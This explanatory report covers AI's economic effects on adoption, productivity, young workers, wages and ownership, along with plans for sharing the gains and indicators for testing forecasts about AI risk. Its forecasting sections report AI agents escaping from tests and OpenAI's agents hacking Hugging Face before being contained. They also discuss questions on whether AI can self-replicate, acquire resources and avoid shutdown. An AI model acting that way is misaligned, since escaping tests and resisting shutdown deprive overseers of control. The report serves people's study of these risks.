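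Most American businesses still don't use AI. When the Census Bureau first asked in September 2023, 3.7% of firms reported using it, according to the think tank Employ America. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis' *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) reports that the share recently rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, though these newer figures come from a broader question than the 2023 one. In McKinsey's survey, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisations used AI regularly, but large companies make up a much larger share of that survey than of the American economy.

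US productivity has improved, but not dramatically. According to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), American workers outside farming produced 2.1% more per hour in the third quarter than a year earlier. The 3.6% in the title is the quarter's growth expressed as an annual rate. Since the end of 2019, productivity has grown by 2.2% a year, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. At the newer rate, output per hour would double in about 32 years instead of 47.

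That would be a large benefit over a lifetime, but AI can't explain all of the faster growth, which began three years before ChatGPT. The rate is also far below the explosive growth in the abundance essays and closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor expect from a normal technology.

### Why early figures may be too low

A company that adopts AI often has to reorganise before it benefits, as factories did with electricity, so its measured productivity can fall before it rises. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern a productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm with 100 workers assigns ten of them to redesign its work for two years. Its measured output falls by 10% in the meantime, because statisticians don't count the redesign as output. If all 100 workers then become 30% more productive, output ends up 30% above where it started, but a measurement in the second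 year would have shown only the fall.

Output statistics also leave out most of the value of free services. Brynjolfsson and Avinash Collis asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. The average was $98, which comes to about $97 billion a year across 82 million users in 2024. People may not know what they would accept, but the true value is surely above the zero that a free service adds directly to GDP.

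Studies also take time, so most of the figures above describe people using older models. Still, AI has advanced furthest in software, so gains in fields such as nursing or construction could be smaller. Demirer and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries.

### Young workers

If AI were replacing workers, beginners would probably be affected first, because they often do the simplest tasks. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) looks for this effect in the records of ADP, an American payroll company. It follows the same firms, which together had 3.5 to 5 million employees, from January 2021 to June 2026, and groups occupations by how much of the work AI could do.

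Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the occupations more exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the others. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15%. More experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%.

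*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) instead uses the US government's monthly household survey to study graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August, when many are searching for a first job. According to Reporter.gr, unemployment in this group averaged 7.3% in summer 2026. TechRadar's *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect* gives a range of 6.3% to 7.8% for earlier summers since 2022. Fairlie and Wu also counted graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking, and still found no significant increase.

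Both results could be right. If employers now hire only 81 of every 100 graduates who would once have become programmers or analysts, and 15 of the other 19 find different work, the exposed occupations lose 19% of their young workers but only four more people are unemployed. Those 15 may still earn less than they had hoped. The household survey is also less precise. In a sample of 1,000 graduates, a rate of 7.3% has a margin of error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the survey could easily miss a real increase of one point.

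The cause of the payroll gap is also disputed. The economist David Deming says in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out, and he suspects remote work. Managers may find it harder to train beginners they rarely see. The Daily Upside's *Don't Blame AI for College-Grad Unemployment* reports a Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimate that remote work explains 64% of the rise in young graduates' unemployment since the pandemic.

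Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap remains after they account for remote work and is concentrated in jobs where people use AI to replace tasks rather than to help with them. But they don't claim to have shown that AI caused it. The gap shrinks when they control for education, and it is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's data, which overrepresent large firms and exposed occupations. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also cites national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no clear effect of AI on total employment.

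In *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms, who expected AI to reduce hiring of experienced workers and, more strongly, of beginners. In an experiment in the same survey, managers who read about complex work were 0.54 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of hiring a beginner than those who read about standardised work. If managers act this way, beginners can protect themselves by learning harder tasks, but firms may offer fewer of the easy jobs in which people used to learn those tasks.

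Managers' forecasts of workforce cuts from AI may be too high. The share of McKinsey respondents who expected AI to shrink their workforce in 2025 was about double the share who reported a year later that it had. In the intelligence curse argument, a hiring freeze comes first and layoffs follow. So far, the evidence fits only the hiring freeze.

### Wages, profits and ownership

Workers are receiving a shrinking share of what American businesses produce. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) put labour's share at 53.0% in the third quarter, the lowest since its records began in 1947. After inflation, hourly pay rose by only 1.0% over the year, less than half as much as output per hour.

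AI is probably not yet the main reason that workers' share of income is falling. GDN Online points out that the share has been falling for decades as unions weakened and companies moved well-paid work abroad. Most companies also report that AI has had no effect on profit, so it seems unlikely to have moved much income from workers to owners. The trend still weakens the case for optimism, because the economy was already sharing its gains less widely before AI added much to them.

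Revenue from selling AI goes to a few companies. Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) suggest that the two developers together take in about $135 billion a year, though both figures come from unnamed sources. Nvidia, which sells chips to them and others, had $96 billion of revenue in a single quarter. These figures are revenue before expenses, and the developers spend enormous sums on computing.

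The richest tenth of American households own nearly 90% of the shares that households hold, although anyone can buy shares in companies such as Nvidia. If AI raised the value of household shares by an average of $10,000 per household and ownership stayed as it is now, households in the top tenth would gain about $90,000 on average, and the rest would gain about $1,100.

### Cheap AI and poorer countries

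Access to AI is spreading much faster than ownership. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens (short pieces of text) in under two years. Companies also offer capable chatbots for free, so a student with a phone can now get better tutoring than most families could afford a few years ago.

The most demanding uses are still expensive. About a fifth of McKinsey's respondents said operating costs had limited their use of AI. Hardly any school or small business could afford to use AI as heavily as OpenAI's own researchers do.

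Poorer countries are adopting AI quickly but from a low level. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, used OpenAI's data to show that by May 2025 ChatGPT use was growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest. Microsoft, which measures AI use more broadly, estimated that 24.7% of working-age people in the global North and 14.1% in the South used AI in late 2025, and that the gap was widening. Both findings can be true. If use rises from 2% to 6% in one country and from 20% to 30% in another, it grows faster in the first, but the gap between them widens from 18 to 24 percentage points.

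About 2.2 billion people don't use the internet at all, so free chatbots can't reach them directly. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues warn in *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) that uneven use of coding tools could widen gaps in skill and income. But an assistant like Penda's may help more where doctors are scarce than in a city with many specialists.

Even universal access to AI would not give everyone a share in the companies that make it. A translator might value an AI system at $98 a month and get it for free, but lose $3,000 a month because her clients use the same system instead of paying her. She would be $2,902 a month worse off despite having full access. If she owned a large enough share of the company, its profits could replace her lost income. She could also vote on how the company behaves, whereas the company can raise a user's price or close her account.

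### Plans for sharing the gains

Governments already share some of AI's gains through ordinary taxes, pensions and public health care. They have done much less to prepare for a world in which AI does most of the work, and no national government appears to have enacted a dividend funded by AI profits.

| Kind of plan | Enacted | Only proposed for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Public wealth funds | Alaska's and Norway's oil funds | National funds that own shares in AI companies |
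| Taxes | Ordinary taxes on company profits | Taxes on tokens, computing power or robots |
| Income support | Unemployment insurance | A basic income for everyone |
| Spreading ownership | US investment accounts for children | Giving every adult shares in AI companies |

An American law of July 2025 created the children's accounts. The government deposits $1,000 for each child born from 2025 to 2028 and invests it in American shares. At a 7% return, the deposit would grow to about $3,400 by the child's eighteenth birthday. The accounts are a step toward wider ownership, but they leave out today's workers, and $3,400 wouldn't replace anyone's wages for long.

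The US government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, but citizens receive no dividend from it. The South Korean policy often called the first robot tax, from 2017, reduced a tax break for automation rather than taxing robots.

In October 2025 Anthropic published a list of policy ideas that included taxes on tokens and national wealth funds. That month, OpenAI's nonprofit foundation received about 26% of the company in a restructuring, a stake then worth about $130 billion. This could pay for a great deal of medical research. But the restructuring also removed the cap on what investors could earn, and everything above that cap had been promised to the nonprofit. The stake belongs to the foundation rather than the public, and the foundation decides how to spend the money.

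Income support has better evidence behind it than most of these plans. In 2024, Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported on an experiment, partly funded by Altman, that gave 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years. The recipients didn't stop working, but they worked 1.3 hours less a week than people who got $50 a month, and their income apart from the payments was about $1,500 a year lower. The experiment can't show what would happen if everyone got the money, or if there were few jobs to go back to.

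A tax on AI would raise little today. If governments took 10% of the $135 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic receive in a year and divided it among 270 million American adults, each would get $50. If AI revenue grew to $5 trillion, each adult would get about $1,850 from the same tax. Legislators could pass the tax now, while companies have little to lose from it, but voters have little reason to demand it yet.

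These national plans would also do little for people abroad. If an American company's AI replaced call-centre workers in the Philippines, most of the profits, and any dividend funded by taxing them, would go to the United States. The Philippines would lose the workers' wages, though it would get cheaper software.

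## Which observations would settle the question

Optimists and critics can both find support for their views in the evidence from 2026. When the European Commission starts questioning AI companies, optimists can cite this as the start of enforcement, while critics can point to how long it took. The two sides could make progress by saying in advance what they expect to happen if they are right and what would count against their views.

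### What makes an indicator useful

An indicator is useful if the rival views predict different values for it, people can measure it soon, and companies and governments would find it hard to fake.

An example with invented numbers shows how much one observation should change someone's mind. Suppose a person thinks there is a 30% chance that society is on track, then observes something that had a 60% chance of happening if society is on track and a 20% chance if it isn't. Out of 100 possible worlds, society is on track in 30, and the observation occurs in 18 of those. It also occurs in 14 of the other 70. Society is therefore on track in 18 of the 32 worlds where the observation occurs, so the person should now think the chance is about 56%.

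The likelihood ratio here is 3 (0.6 ÷ 0.2). If the observation had not occurred, the person should have lowered their estimate to about 18%.

Counts of summits, bills and speeches are weak evidence because their likelihood ratios are close to 1. Governments hold AI summits when AI is in the news, whether or not they plan to act. If another summit has a probability of 0.95 when society is on track and 0.9 when it isn't, it should raise the estimate only from 30% to 31%. Ten summits would raise it to 42% if they were independent, but they mostly have the same cause, so the later ones add almost nothing.

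An indicator that people can fake also has a lower likelihood ratio. Suppose companies are likely to publish thorough independent audits if society is on track (a probability of 0.5) and unlikely to if it isn't (0.1). Such audits would raise the estimate from 30% to 68%. But if companies can choose a lenient auditor and publish only a flattering summary, they may do so even when society is off track. If that raises the 0.1 to 0.4, the same audits would raise the estimate only to 35%.

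### Two camps look for a crux

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, organised an unusually thorough search for such indicators. The study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), brought together 22 people who disagreed about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

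Eleven participants were sceptics, including nine "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events. The other eleven were worried about AI, and many were safety researchers. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, had suggested some of these participants. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

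They looked for cruxes as follows:

1. Participants read background material, debated online and held video calls in pairs, where each had to summarise the other's view.
2. Together with the organisers, they came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, and the organisers turned the best into 37 precise questions. All but one would have an answer by about 2030.
3. Participants estimated how likely each event was, and how likely an AI catastrophe would be if it happened.
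4. The organisers calculated how much each answer should change a participant's forecast, and whether it should bring the two groups closer together.

Most participants revised their forecasts during the project, but the two groups remained far apart. The median forecast of catastrophe fell from 25% to 20% in the concerned group and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics. The groups could describe each other's arguments well, so their disagreement probably wasn't due to a simple misunderstanding.

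The question expected to bring sceptics and concerned participants closest together was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair, the sceptic's forecast of catastrophe was 0.2% and the concerned participant's was 22.9%. A "yes" would widen the gap from 22.7 points to about 30, because the concerned participant would become much more worried. A "no", which both thought more likely, would narrow it to about 19. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to remove, on average, only about 5% of the disagreement.

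A consistent forecaster's estimate today has to equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. So someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% can't also think they are more than 10% likely to raise it above 1% soon.

The groups also disagreed mainly about events long after 2030. The typical concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the typical sceptic expected this in 2450. Their forecasts of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics.

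### Questions that only one side cares about

Concerned participants and sceptics would each learn most from whether people like themselves had changed their minds by 2030. Concerned participants would become much less worried if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk, but the same result wouldn't change the typical sceptic's forecast. Both sides need to trust whoever judges an indicator, which is a good reason to prefer court records and official statistics to expert opinion.

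A question about regulation would also tend to push the groups apart. The question was whether the US government would adopt at least four of twelve AI policies that Luke Muehlhauser had suggested. The typical concerned participant put the probability at 65%, and the typical sceptic put it at 15%. If the government didn't adopt them, the concerned participants would become more worried, but most sceptics wouldn't. The sceptics evidently weren't relying on regulation to keep people safe. Barnett, who does expect regulation, would have more reason than the sceptics to worry if a bill failed in Congress.

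The typical participant in each group also said that a US law requiring tests before release wouldn't change their forecast. Such a law might make AI safer, but it might also mean that something alarming had persuaded Congress to pass it. Yet three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts during the project attributed the change to policymakers and the public taking AI more seriously, so people may not be good at predicting what will change their minds.

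Very fast economic growth would also be ambiguous evidence. When participants considered a year in which the world economy grew by more than 15%, ten thought it would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four saw no difference. Some took such growth as a sign that people could control powerful AI, and others as a sign that AI had become dangerous.

The study was small, and some of its forecasts were unstable. For example, concerned participants gave a median probability of 37% that an existential catastrophe would follow two AI disasters, the second worse than the first, when they spent ten minutes on the question, but 17% when they spent an hour. The main question was about survival, so the study provides little evidence about whether people would share the benefits of AI or reach a near-best future.

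### Better questions from interviews

The institute's second study, *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), tested a way to find better questions. The researchers interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk, and asked each for plausible events that would greatly change their estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 questions, which eight superforecasters rated.

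Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites. But the superforecasters expected to learn little from even the best questions. The table shows how much they expected to learn from each answer, as a percentage of what they would learn from knowing for certain whether AI would cause extinction.

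| Question | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|
| Does AI cause many deaths, followed by an ineffective response? | 6.3% |
| Do AI systems shut many people out of ordinary life? | 3.6% |
| Does a developer try to disable an AI that seeks power? | 1.6% |
| Best question from a forecasting website | 0.3% |

The top question combines a harm with society's response to it. This is close to the disagreement between Barnett and his critics, who all expect AI to cause harm, though only Barnett expects a good response. The same approach works for smaller incidents, so settling the argument doesn't require waiting for many deaths. For example, a pause in training is more informative just after a serious incident than in a quiet month.

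The second question is relevant to the argument about gradual disempowerment. For example, the answer would be yes if, by 2030, AI systems had kept at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

McCaslin and colleagues warn that their sample was small. Their experts were also highly concerned about AI, while their superforecasters were fairly sceptical, so it is hard to tell whether the groups valued different questions because of their expertise or their views on the risk. The public can forecast some of the questions in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), which stays open until 2100.

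### How the questions stand now

Most of the questions in the two studies have more than three years left to run. The table shows five from the first study, with the median probability each group gave in 2023 that the event would happen by 2030.

| Event | Concerned | Sceptics | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US rules require tests before AI systems are released | 80% | 10% | Not yet, though Congress has several bills |
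| Evaluators conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | Apparently no such finding on all three, though agents have escaped from tests |
| A developer tries to disable an expensive AI after it seeks power | 30% | 5% | Arguably yes |
| Countries enforce a pause in AI research for at least six months | 5% | 3% | No |
| AI causes over 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within three days | 17% | 3% | No known case |

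The third event is hard to judge. Hacking counts as power-seeking in this question, and OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI moved to contain them and later paused training, but it isn't clear that either step counts as disabling an AI system. If either does, the concerned group's forecast looks better than the sceptics' on this question. But a "yes" would raise the typical sceptic's forecast of catastrophe only from 0.1% to 0.2%.

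### Barnett's market

Barnett gave a 60–90% chance that the United States would adopt rules with sensible tests for AI deception before 2035, which is a more specific forecast than most predictions about AI policy. He listed tests that would count, such as placing a model in a simulation, altering its internal settings and then questioning it, or using a second model as a lie detector. He didn't claim that any of them would always work.

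The market meets the first criterion poorly, because people who disagree with Barnett can expect the same result. One of his critics bet on "yes" but expected deceptive AI to remain a mostly unsolved problem in 2035 even if superintelligence hadn't arrived. A law requiring the tests would therefore show that governments respond to AI risk, as Barnett predicted, but not that their response works. The market also runs for eight more years, during which AI could change enormously.

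Forecasts from Barnett's critics weren't much better as tests. One gave a 40% chance that, by late 2025, respected AI safety experts from different camps would call President Biden's executive order largely unhelpful. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which left little time to see whether it helped. Another critic suggested forecasting how many Americans would call AI the most important issue in 2028. Barnett replied that he cared more about how strict, broad and well designed the rules were. He was right that public concern is a poor proxy for regulation, but the strictness and quality of rules are much harder to measure.

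### Ten indicators for the end of 2027

The indicators below are meant to be easier to read. The thresholds are original to this report, and no study has tested them. "On track" means consistent with the trajectory claim. A result between the two thresholds favours neither side.

| Indicator | Who publishes it | Latest reading | Favours "on track" | Favours "off track" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First penalty or corrective order against a frontier developer | European Commission, US state attorneys general | None under the new frontier laws | One that makes a company change its testing or releases | None, and no formal case open |
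| Independent safety audits | Auditors and companies | None yet under the White House accord | Three of the six signatories publish full findings | No signatory publishes more than a summary |
| Time from the start of an incident to its disclosure | Companies and regulators | From about a week to over three months | Median under 7 days | Median over 30 days |
| US law that lets officials stop a dangerous release | Congress | Bills only | Such a law passes | No such law, or preemption without one |
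| Costly pause while a rival advances | Companies, with outside evaluators confirming it | 11 days in autumn 2026 | At least 90 days | None over 30 days, despite another serious incident |
| US–China commitment on AI that each side can check | Both governments | Promises with no agreed way to check them | At least one | None, or the talks end |
| British and American testing institutes' budgets, compared with company spending | Governments and companies | Roughly $1 for every $7,500 | $1 for every $2,500 or less | $1 for every $10,000 or more |
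| Labour's share of US business output | Bureau of Labor Statistics | 53.0%, a record low | 53% or more | Below 51.5% |
| Law that gives people generally a share of AI profits | National legislatures | None | One large economy passes one | None, while labour's share falls |
| Official process for deciding whether AI systems have experiences that matter morally | Governments | None | One, with a fixed date for review | None, and more bans on legal personhood |

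The costly pause is probably the best of the ten observations, since a company would have to give up customers and perhaps its lead to fake one. The rival matters because a company that is far ahead, or whose competitors have all paused too, loses little by waiting. The threshold also has to depend on another serious incident occurring, because if nothing alarming happened in 2027, we would learn very little from the absence of a long pause.

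A first penalty would be good evidence that society is on track, but its absence would be only weak evidence against, because European cases are slow. The Commission opened formal proceedings against the social network X under a similar law in December 2023 and imposed its first fine two years later. At that speed, a case opened against an AI developer in January 2027 would produce a fine in early 2029. Suppose the chance of a penalty or order by the end of 2027 is 0.3 if society is on track and 0.1 if it isn't. A penalty or order by then would raise the estimate that society is on track from 30% to 56%, as in the first example, but the absence of both would lower it only to 25%.

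The third indicator measures time from the start of an incident because a company could meet a deadline that runs from discovery by making little effort to detect incidents. To find out how much companies miss, regulators could secretly plant harmless test incidents and see how quickly companies report them.

The budget comparison divides the $725 billion of capital spending that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned for 2026 by the sum of the institutes' latest known budgets. Those budgets are from earlier years, so the ratio is only rough. The ratio would also pass the threshold if AI spending fell by two-thirds, even if nobody tested any more models.

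Labour's share is the most reliable number in the table but the least informative about AI, because it could fall for other reasons, or stay level while AI income went mostly to a few highly paid employees. A law on sharing profits would clearly show that people were preparing, but both sides should expect none by the end of 2027.

The last indicator addresses the third view, that avoiding disaster isn't enough. A government that set up such a process would be looking for a mistake that nobody complains about. The fixed review date matters more than the first answer, because a society that must revisit the question in ten years can still change its answer.

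These indicators aren't independent. A serious incident in early 2027 could lead to a penalty, a long pause and a new law within months, and someone who counted these as three separate pieces of evidence would become too confident. Most of the indicators also concern the United States and Europe, although a catastrophe could start elsewhere.

### What no observation by 2027 can settle

Another year without a catastrophe would be almost no evidence that the risk of one is low. The chance of getting through 2027 safely is 99% if the risk is 1% a year, and 99.9% if it is 0.1%. Someone who gave the lower figure a 30% chance should raise that only to 30.2% after a safe year.

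Some of the dispute is about AI systems that don't exist yet. Researchers can test whether today's models deceive people, but a good result wouldn't show that much more capable models will be honest. Bad results are more informative, because a problem that nobody could fix in weak systems is unlikely to disappear by itself in stronger ones.

The gradual disempowerment argument will also be hard to test by 2027, because firms and states will almost certainly still need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Stable wages and elections therefore wouldn't refute it, though early losses of bargaining power would support it. Value drift over many generations of AI would be even harder to see in one year.

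No measurement can show whether a common-sense utopia has most of the value a future could have, because the answer depends on what is good.

### How each side could explain away bad results

An optimist could always say that the correction hasn't come yet. If the Commission fines nobody, perhaps companies are obeying the law, and if they disclose more incidents, perhaps they have become better at finding them. Any of these explanations might be true, but if someone accepts them all, no failure could count against their view. Barnett's version is easier to test than most, since it would be wrong if serious incidents kept occurring and the rules stayed the same for several years.

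Critics can also explain away evidence against their view. They could call a fine too small to matter, an audit captured by industry, a long pause a publicity stunt and a new law full of loopholes. If nothing terrible happened, they could say that society had been lucky. Critics who dismiss every good result this way would have no way to learn that society was on track.

Both habits appeared in the forecasting study. One sceptic thought people would probably work harder on safety if they discovered that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Some concerned participants said the same discovery would make them less worried because it would show that testing worked. Both points are reasonable, so even a frightening result could leave some people on both sides more hopeful.

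The best protection is for people to write down their forecasts before the results arrive. Suppose an optimist gives a 70% chance that at least five of the ten indicators will favour "on track" at the end of 2027, and a critic gives 15%. A neutral reader who starts out 30% confident in the optimist's view, and takes both forecasts as fair statements of the two views, should move to about 67% if this happens and about 13% if it doesn't.
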